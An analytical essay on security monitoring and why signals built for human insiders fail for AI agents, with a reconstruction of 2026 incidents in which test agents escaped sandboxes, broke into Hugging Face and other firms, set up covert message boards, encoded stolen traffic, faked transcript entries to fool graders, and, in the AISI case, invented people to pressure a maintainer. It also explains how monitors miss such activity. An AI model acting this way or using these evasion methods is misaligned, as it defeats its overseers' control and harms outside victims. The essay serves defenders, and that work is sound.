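# Monitoring assumptions about human adversaries that fail for AI agents

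## How monitoring tells a hostile user from an honest one

Security monitoring is the practice of recording what the users of a computer system do and searching the record for signs that one of them is hostile. Organisations need it because passwords and permissions don't stop a thief with a stolen password or an employee who has turned against the firm. Most of the signs that monitors look for come from some forty years of experience with human offenders, who get tired, make mistakes, act out of debt or resentment, and take a risk whenever they bring in an accomplice.

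An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. Agents now work alongside people in many organisations, often with broad permissions. In 2026 some agents broke into real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents don't sleep or have debts, but some of the signs used to spot hostile people should still work on them. It is hard to guess which ones without knowing why each sign works on people.

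### From log to alert

The idea of finding misuse in a computer's own records goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study for a customer that kept years of usage data on tape, largely for accounting. The firm proposed using the same data for security, and it ranked internal offenders by how hard they would be to find. A masquerader uses someone else's identifier and password, so the account shows extra use beyond its owner's, perhaps at unusual hours or in unusual volume. A legitimate user who misuses his own access is harder to find, since the log may show nothing abnormal. The clandestine user is the hardest to find, because he has seized control of the machine below the level at which it writes its log and can keep his activity out of it.

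Dorothy Denning turned this into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her premise was that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the offender. Each audit record in her model lists a subject (usually a user), an action, an object such as a file or program, any error that resulted, the resources consumed and the time. Statistical profiles describe how a given subject normally uses a given object. Rules compare each new record with the profile, update the profile, and write an anomaly record when the two differ too much. The model doesn't depend on a particular machine or attack.

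Intrusion detection grew out of that work, but insider-threat programmes started from case files. In these programmes, an organisation vets, monitors and reports on people who already have legitimate access. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University says its first insider-threat guide, published in 2005, described twelve practices that would have prevented or detected the malicious activity in 150 cases from US critical infrastructure. The seventh edition, the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), draws on more than 3,000 incidents. In each, a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so the incidents only cover insiders who were caught. Fifteen of the forty data sources that the guide recommends are non-technical, including background checks, disciplinary records and travel reports. It is not obvious what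 several of these would contain for an AI agent.

Banks and telephone companies had far more data and a commercial interest in the cost of each investigation. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes the aim of the analysis as giving every account or transaction a suspicion score. Investigators start with the scores that are highest or have suddenly jumped.

All of these fields use much the same procedure, though their terms differ. The system logs events, such as a login, a file read or a payment. Software condenses the events into features, which are numbers describing a session or a day. It compares each feature with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour (called a behavioural profile when it covers one account, person or agent), and turns the difference into a score. Any score above a chosen threshold raises an alert. Someone then triages the alerts, deciding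 which to investigate and how urgently.

James P. Anderson Co. worked through a small example with login times. For each user, take the number of logins in every hour of one day (A) and of another day about twenty days away (B), and add up the squared differences over the 24 hours:

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

Five users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. A threshold of 40 flags two of them, and a threshold of 50 flags one. The scores alone give no basis for choosing between the two thresholds. The firm also noticed that the feature fails altogether for a user who normally works at every hour of every day, because no login can fall outside that user's normal hours. Such a user was unusual in 1980, but the description fits an AI agent fairly well.

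A good score doesn't help if triage goes wrong. Gardner and colleagues describe a senior financial analyst who came to the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. Over two years he took and sold more than two million records. His employer noticed the Sunday visits but attributed them to hard work, which is probably the right explanation for most employees who come in on a Sunday.

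### Who the hostile user might be

Official definitions of an insider assume a person. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), refers to someone who will use "his or her authorized access" to do harm. CISA added material on AI when it revised its guide for insider-threat programmes on 9 September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The new material covers AI as a means of deceiving employees but not AI agents as insiders, an omission that several security executives pointed out in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer had already proposed replacing "person" with "entity" so that the definition fits AI as well, in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute.

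The repaired definition works, but it uses one word for very different cases. A misaligned agent pursues something its developer or operator did not want, with no outsider directing it. Like a legitimate user who misuses his access, it uses its own account, credentials and ordinary tools. It may also have behaved the same way since it was first deployed, so there may be no earlier, honest period to compare it with.

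A subverted agent is one that an outsider has caused to act on their behalf. If the outsider planted instructions, for example in a web page that the agent reads during a task, the agent changes partway through the task and a monitor has some chance of detecting the change. If the outsider tampered with the training data, there may be no such change to detect, because the agent was already subverted when it started work.

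Attackers also run their own agents. Such an agent starts as an outsider and becomes a masquerader once it has stolen a password, quite possibly for a human's account. "Hostile agent" covers all of these cases. "Hostile" means that the operator or the victim would not have permitted what the agent did, whether or not there was malice, and a log can provide evidence of little more than that. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone or something acts with legitimate credentials, it is hard to tell malicious intent from a simple mistake or a compromised account.

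Whether an agent counts as an insider or an intruder depends on which organization is classifying it. An agent that escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company is an insider to the developer and an intruder to the company, and the two will have quite different records of it.

### What a signal is worth

A signal is an observable trace that is more likely if the actor is hostile than if the actor is honest. How much more likely is its likelihood ratio:

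likelihood ratio = P(trace | hostile) ÷ P(trace | honest)

In an invented example, a company's records show a login between midnight and five in the morning in 50% of hostile users' sessions and 2% of honest users' sessions. The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25, so a night login multiplies the odds that a session is hostile by 25. The absence of a night login is weaker evidence that the session is honest. Its ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.5, so it roughly halves the odds that the session is hostile.

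When AI agents do the work instead, hostile agents still log in at night in half of their sessions, as the hostile people did. Honest agents now do the same, because they aren't restricted to office hours. The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1, so a night login no longer helps tell hostile agents from honest ones. The signal fails only because honest behaviour changed, so an analyst who studied only attacks would miss the failure.

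Ratios from different signals multiply, as long as the signals are independent among hostile users and also among honest ones. A signal with a ratio of 25 and another with a ratio of 40 together give 1,000. This arithmetic underlies the advice of Gardner and colleagues to correlate logs from many sources. In one of their cases, an insider switched off the antivirus software, installed malware, got into her supervisor's system and planted destructive code on a critical server. The organisation did not think any single warning sign was worth a closer look. But the independence condition is easy to violate. A login at 3 a.m. and a badge swipe at 2.50 a.m. are nearly the same piece of evidence, so multiplying their ratios counts it twice. Dependence between signals also means that monitoring loses more than it seems to in the move from people to agents. Night logins, weekend work and very long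 sessions are all useful evidence because honest people go home. Since agents don't, several of the ratios being multiplied fall towards 1 together.

A ratio also changes after the analyst measures it, because offenders who learn about a detection method change their behaviour. Bolton and Hand observe this of fraudsters, but note that new ones keep arriving who have not heard of the method, so old methods remain worth running. In the RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be better than people at learning to avoid detection, though this is a judgement they offer without measurements. If they are right, the ratios will change faster for agents. There may also be fewer naive offenders, because copies of one model tend to know the same things.

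### Why most alerts are false

A ratio of 25 is far too weak for most purposes because hostile sessions are rare. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them hostile. The night-login rule for people flags 5 of the hostile sessions and 2% of the honest ones, or about 20,000. An investigator would open about 4,000 alerts for each hostile session found.

A much better detector helps less than one would expect. Let it catch 90% of hostile sessions, with a false-positive rate (the share of honest activity that it flags) of only 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is true:

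P(hostile | alert) = P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ [P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(alert | honest) × P(honest)]

= 0.9 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

The detector raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. The share is this low because the detector's likelihood ratio is 900, while the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

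Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. The share therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Early rules had false-alarm rates that were far too high. The James P. Anderson Co. prototype reported any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean on some feature, and if a feature follows a normal distribution, that cut-off flags about 1% of honest sessions.

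In practice, a detector fails when the person who reads its output stops trusting it. Nobody had tested when this happens in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on research into process control in power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He added an older piece of advice from burglars, which is to defeat an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

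Software, including AI, can now read a thousand alerts with little human labour, which solves part of the problem. But a second stage of triage is also a detector, and the same arithmetic applies to it. Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are true, so raising the odds that an alert is true to even takes a likelihood ratio of about 111. That has to come from evidence the first stage did not use, so checking the login time again would not help.

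AI agents change the base rate of intrusions. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions, and agents that work around the clock have the same effect. But he also assumed a small, steady rate of intrusion. That is reasonable for a workforce of separate people, where one or two may turn hostile in a year. With AI, thousands of instances, or running copies of a model, can run at once from the same weights. If those weights carry a hostile tendency, there could be no hostile sessions for months, and then they could make up a large share of the total. Axelsson remarked that an installation where 30% of activity was intrusive would have a serious problem, but he did not need to consider the rate rising to that level overnight.

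### Unusual does not mean malicious

Some detectors look for behavior seen in past offenders. Security engineers call this signature detection. The closest equivalent in fraud analytics is a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples of fraudulent and legitimate records. Bolton and Hand note that it finds only kinds of fraud that have happened before. Detectors of hostile agents have little to learn from, because few real cases of AI insiders had become public when Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 have added only some. So for now, a monitor of agents has to rely on the other approach, anomaly detection, which treats any departure from the baseline as suspect.

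Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection had been studied so widely but was rarely used on working networks. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise an attack because it resembles nothing seen before. Honest network traffic also varies so much that a healthy network constantly produces new patterns. When the detector flags one, the operator still has to work out whether anything is wrong, a difficulty Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised giving a detector a narrow task, with a specific threat in mind and a reason why the chosen features should reveal it.

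They object to the inference people draw from Denning's premise. Attacks may look unusual, as the premise holds, but it does not follow that unusual activity is an attack. That inference repeats the base-rate mistake of treating the probability of a trace given an attack as the probability of an attack given the trace. Bolton and Hand are equally careful about fraud. They write that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, and that a high score is a reason to investigate further.

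The premise does not always hold. Gardner and colleagues warn that a baseline may absorb an attack already in progress, and that the danger grows the longer the organisation collects data for it. Axelsson mentions that an attacker can also do this deliberately, by slowly training the system to treat his activities as normal. A misaligned agent would not need to do so if the organisation had built the baseline from that agent's own first weeks of work.

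### Judging a signal when the user is an agent

Judging a signal starts with identifying the human trait that causes it. The trait may belong to the offender, like fear of discovery, or to honest colleagues, like the need for sleep in the night-login example. The next step is to ask whether an AI agent has that trait or some other property that leaves the same trace. For example, an employee who is about to resign may copy a whole directory because time is short, and an agent may leave the same log entries because copying takes it no effort. The last step is to ask how often honest agents leave the trace, since that rate sets the denominator of the fraction.

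The answers lead to one of four verdicts: the signal carries over, needs new thresholds, loses its value, or reverses its meaning. The invented figures below illustrate each verdict for a signal that appears with 50% of hostile people and 2% of honest ones, a ratio of 25.

| Verdict | Hostile agents that leave the trace | Honest agents that leave the trace | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | 50% | 2% | 25 |
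| Needs new thresholds | 100% at the old threshold, 40% at a new one | 100% at the old threshold, 2% at a new one | 1, then 20 |
| Loses its value | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Reverses its meaning | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse because a signal that only needs a new threshold also shows a ratio of 1 under the old one. For example, a rule might flag anyone who opens more than 200 files in an hour. If every agent opens more than that, the rule can't distinguish hostile agents from honest ones. A limit of 20,000 may distinguish them if hostile agents tend to open far more files than honest ones do. No such limit exists for night logins when both groups keep the same hours. A reversal is the most dangerous result for anyone who leaves the old rule running. If honest agents often request files they aren't allowed to open, while hostile agents check their permissions first,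 a refused request is evidence of honesty. A rule that flags refused requests then sends investigators to the wrong sessions.

The verdict also depends on whose account the agent is using. The ratio of 1 for night logins assumes that the account belongs to an agent, so the honest users are also agents. When an attacker's agent logs in with a stolen human password, the honest user is the account's human owner, who sleeps at night. A 3 a.m. login to an accountant's account can therefore be strong evidence of an attacker, even if the same login to her software agent's account would be no evidence.

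## What monitors caught and missed when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had halted a test in which agents were targeting real people. All of these agents were doing cybersecurity exercises, and nobody had told them to attack outsiders. They count as hostile in the sense used above because the people running the tests would not have permitted what they did.

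OpenAI's case has the fullest record. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account, appeared the same day. Its three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, so the history of the alerts comes only from OpenAI. Much of that history reflects badly on the company, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out.

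### The alerts at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that supplied them with software packages, and many used the same credentials for it.

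Those credentials also let agents use the server as a message board by leaving files for one another. The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked for a file that its task required. On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to fetch pages from the public internet for them. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The attack on Hugging Face about 46 days later depended on both. OpenAI does not identify the team or record any response.

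A security tool raised its first alert a month later. On the evening of 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators. The next day the tool reported a port sweep, a technique intruders use to map a network by trying many ports to see which services respond. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

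OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but one possible reason is that agents in a hacking test may well scan networks whether or not they stay within bounds. A port sweep in that setting probably has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. But by then the responders had much better evidence in the message board, because OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and nothing in the exercise called for one. The employer of the analyst who copied mortgage records on Sundays made a similar mistake.

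The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. They installed plugins that ran commands on the server, and they used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and the responders who investigated found a user account, repositories and plugins that no employee had authorised. The overload led to the agents' discovery, and they might have controlled the server for longer if they had used it less.

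This time the responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. They also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. But eight days after responders had found the message board, the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know what it was or why it mattered.

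The repair closed one hole in Artifactory but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for others. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board, writing their messages in directory names instead of files. A monitor that checked only files for messages would have missed it.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in its software. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes no alert on its side during those three days, possibly in part because the agents' traffic left through services that had some legitimate reason to contact the outside world. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown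 AI agent system had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests that deal with accounts and permissions) from roles belonging to Artifactory, a package server. Package servers normally make a narrow range of these requests, which probably made the change easier to see. The calls were part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of the agents involved ran on a different model and had found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. So even this alert did not detect the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

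Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of an underlying machine. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

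On 20 July, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. The agents had been storing stolen material in somebody's account at a third company. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own intrusion, and its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The software developer Simon Willison points out, in a timeline based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the intrusion. By then, more than nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

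### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, sooner and with fewer clues about where it came from. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly-detection system collects security records from many sources, and a language model separates real signals from daily noise. Correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. The base-rate arithmetic shows the need for this kind of second-stage detector.

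Hugging Face doesn't say when the first alert appeared. Agents first extracted data from one of its workers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They made their last move at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. The defenders therefore ended the attack within about two and a half days, which was faster than OpenAI's response but too slow to limit how deep the agents got. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

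It isn't certain whether an alert failed to reach anyone over that weekend. Hugging Face says it has changed its alerting so that a serious alert should reach a responder within minutes, weekends included, which suggests that this didn't reliably happen before. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary of it, several layers of security software produced signals, but the alerts did not gain the severity they should have, so the signals were never connected while the attack was running. A post on a Taiwanese IT forum, knightmare's *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (2026), says that tools had linked some of the signals but that the escalation never properly reached the on-call staff. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the change Hugging Face made. Most likely, the software detected something serious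 and people heard about it late.

Hugging Face says correlating signals exposed the attack, while noze says detection failed because signals were not correlated. Both can be right if the signals were correlated only near the end.

The agents sent commands and stolen data through public services, such as text-sharing sites and Hugging Face's own public datasets, so a filter that blocks disreputable domains had nothing to block. They also encoded the traffic, so some of the evidence was in the logs from the start but nobody could read it. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding key.

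Hugging Face used AI agents in its investigation. According to the company, they analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. The first models it tried, through commercial services, refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Investigating an attack and carrying one out can produce very similar text, which makes it hard for a provider's safety filter to tell them apart, as it was for OpenAI's responders on 27 June.

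### Anthropic's three cases and the AISI test

Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing old test runs, not through an alert. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security executive Ross McKerchar (2026) writes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might conceivably have reached the internet. It found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own transcripts, the records of what the agents read and did, for about three months.

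Two of the three affected organisations also failed to detect the activity, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief US. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it announced the findings. The attacks were not especially sophisticated, and the models used weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login. In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database.

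Anthropic's models did not have to break out of their test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents had to attack a server to get out, and such attacks can set off alarms. Opening a connection that the network permits leaves much less for monitors to notice.

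In another of Anthropic's cases, a model placed a harmful package in PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. The code sent the company's credentials to a collection point. The model had no information that any of the 15 systems existed, so reviewers could not have identified all the victims from its transcript alone.

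CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. By then, one model had already stopped its own attack partway through, when it worked out that the machine it had taken for a simulation was real. Operators cannot count on a model stopping itself, but when one does, the incident may leave little for a monitor to find.

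On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so detection took up to three days. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

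In the worst incident, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It looked into who maintained the project, invented several people, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI's monitoring raised the alert over the agent's Tor traffic rather than its deception. The agent was using Tor to get round network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Had GitHub not restricted its connection, the agent might have deceived the same people over an ordinary one without triggering that alert. AISI acknowledges that its monitoring was general-purpose and not built to watch a test in progress. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, so traffic to GitHub was not in itself suspicious.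 The maintainer had no logs or anomaly scores, and judged without them that the code should not go in.

The table sets the cases side by side. The delays have different starting points, because the organisations do not all report the same events.

| Case | What drew attention | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 May | An internal team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access | 14 days after the first message | None on record |
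| OpenAI, 27 June | Security tool reported a port sweep | Within about a day of the agents becoming administrators | Responders found the message board and let the run continue |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Server failed and monitoring raised an alert | 9 days after the agents became administrators | Rebuilt the server; resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Nothing on record | – | None |
| Hugging Face, by 13 July | Correlated anomalies, triaged by a language model | At most about 2½ days after the first data left | Cut off the agents, replaced credentials, rebuilt machines |
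| OpenAI, 19 July | Security tool reported unusual identity-related calls | 8 days after the first data left Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs after 5½ hours; made the link to Hugging Face the next day |
| Anthropic, 23 July | Staff reviewed old transcripts | About 3 months after the earliest break-in | Stopped cybersecurity evaluations the same day |
| AISI, 28 July | Security monitoring reported Tor traffic | Up to 3 days after the first unsanctioned act | Ended all runs within an hour |

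### Failing to detect and failing to act

Anthropic and AISI detected the problem late but acted within a day once they had evidence, so better detection would have helped them. OpenAI was slow to act on evidence it already had from 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, all before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June its responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, and a more sensitive detector would only have given them another alert about something they already knew. OpenAI also had a detection failure between 11 and 19 July, but by then the intrusion was either under way or over.

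The decision on 27 June is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, C the cost of pausing a run for nothing and L the loss from letting a truly hostile run continue. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L).

If failing to pause for a true alert would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever an alert has more than a 1% chance of being true. In the earlier worked example, about nine in every thousand alerts were true, which is just below that threshold. But a confirmed message board among agents that should have been isolated is far stronger evidence, and pausing a laboratory test causes little more than some delay. The choice would be less clear for a bank deciding whether to freeze its customers' payments.

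OpenAI has since adopted a rule that works much like a low threshold. Its most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The new rule would almost certainly have stopped the 27 June run, provided the port sweep had counted as severe. OpenAI also plans to decide who has the authority to pause a test, and to build software that ends a test when nobody answers the page.

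OpenAI's report gives no false-positive rate for the new alerts, so it is unclear how often the rule would interrupt legitimate work. Hacking tests could set off many false alarms because they deliberately produce a lot of hostile-looking activity. If staff have to halt legitimate work every few days, they may learn to dismiss the alerts, as Axelsson's power-station and paper-mill operators did. OpenAI's main evidence for its new monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, is that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this was a test on a case OpenAI already knew about, and the page would not have been the earliest warning, since the port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in.

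Timing may have made things worse, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its decisions, but Hugging Face's promise to page staff on "any day of the week" suggests that staffing affected decisions at Hugging Face.

OpenAI argues that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction, moves forward one step at a time, or has "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". The outside investigation supports this description of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of them worked together on the attack. The agents could use each other's discoveries, as when one posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message board on 10 July. The agents of 19 July even picked up the tools of earlier ones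 whose runs had ended. A responder who treats each run as a separate attacker will underestimate this coordination, because other agents can still use what a run shared after it is stopped.

Others see less novelty in the incident. Marius Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it an operational security failure. He argues that OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment that its engineers had not designed for it, and gave every supposedly isolated agent access to the same server. McKerchar likewise considers it a containment problem, in which 30-year-old security fundamentals still determined the outcome.

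The alerts mostly support the critics. A port sweep, an overloaded server and a service account making odd requests would also be suspicious if a human intruder had caused them, and the alerts fired even though nobody had designed them for AI agents. OpenAI's conclusion applies more to how people interpreted the alerts. Its responders found agents passing notes in June, but its leaders still did not see why that mattered in July. An assumption that separate runs stay separate would explain this, though OpenAI's report does not show what the staff were thinking. That assumption would not explain why a run was allowed to continue after it had started using a package server to get into the rest of the network.

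### The incidents that are missing

An incident appears in the table only if somebody noticed it and disclosed it publicly. Anthropic's three cases nearly went unnoticed. The company went looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI had discovered its own case through an alert about something else. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. In early August, Meta reported that a model it was testing had broken into another company, according to DHInsights. There are probably more cases that haven't been noticed or disclosed.

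The table leaves out break-ins that nobody discovered, so typical detection delays are longer than the ones it shows. This omission also makes the signals look more dependable than they are. Tor traffic exposed the one AISI incident on record, but working out how often hostile agents use Tor would require a count of all hostile agents, including those that no one caught. The insider-threat case files also leave out insiders who were never caught.

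The victims' experiences give a rough idea of how large the gap might be. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Hugging Face's case isn't typical, because it has a security team with its own language-model triage and faced a noisy attack by hundreds of agents. Small companies with weak passwords are probably less likely to notice a single quiet agent.

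The agents in these tests may have been unusually easy to catch because they were mostly trying to fool the software they believed would score their test, not a security team. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All were small in scale, but they warn that they may have missed more extensive faking, which would have been harder to detect. Wherever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the scoring software, never the human staff. OpenAI similarly found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It also says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues.

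## Working hours, fatigue and speed

People sleep, can only be in one place, and need time to read a screen and type. Several of the oldest rules in security monitoring depend on those limits. The actions that Hugging Face reconstructed after the July attack span four and a half days and provide a rare chance to test these rules on agents.

### Logins outside working hours

A working-hours rule compares the time of each login with the account owner's usual working hours. It separates hostile people from honest ones because a thief with a stolen password may live in another time zone, or may prefer to log in when the owner is away and won't notice. The rule loses its value on accounts that belong to agents, because honest agents log in at night as often as hostile ones.

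The rule still works on a person's account, but less well against agents than against human thieves. A thief nine time zones away has to give up sleep to keep the victim's hours, whereas an attacker can instruct an agent to act only on weekdays between nine and five. A 10 a.m. login is therefore weaker evidence now that the account's owner is the one logging in.

Analysts have used the same trace to work out where intruders live. The classic case is APT1, a hacking group that the security firm Mandiant linked to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In 2014, after the US Justice Department had accused five alleged members of the unit, the security firm FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, analysed the timing of the group's 1,905 recorded remote logins. It found that 97.5% fell on weekdays, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*.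 Three-quarters fell between 8 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m. in China. If the logins had been spread evenly over the week, 71% would have fallen on weekdays and 33% in those eight hours. Mandiant's earlier report, *APT1* (2013), didn't analyse the time of day of the logins, Security Affairs notes, though it is often remembered for doing so. The Justice Department's evidence, drawn from changes to the group's domain names over five years, had the same two daily peaks with a lull at lunchtime. *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) later cited a match with China Standard Time in attributing another group, APT10, to China.

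FireEye conceded that APT1 could have faked its pattern of working Shanghai office hours, but only by going to "painstaking lengths". That was a good argument about human attackers, who would have had to work nights for two years to keep those hours from another continent. An attacker using AI agents can fake the same pattern by changing a scheduler setting.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not keep to working hours. The company recovered about 17,600 of their actions, mostly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The hourly rates below are calculated from the daily counts given by noze.

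| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a control channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Taking data, securing access, cleaning up |

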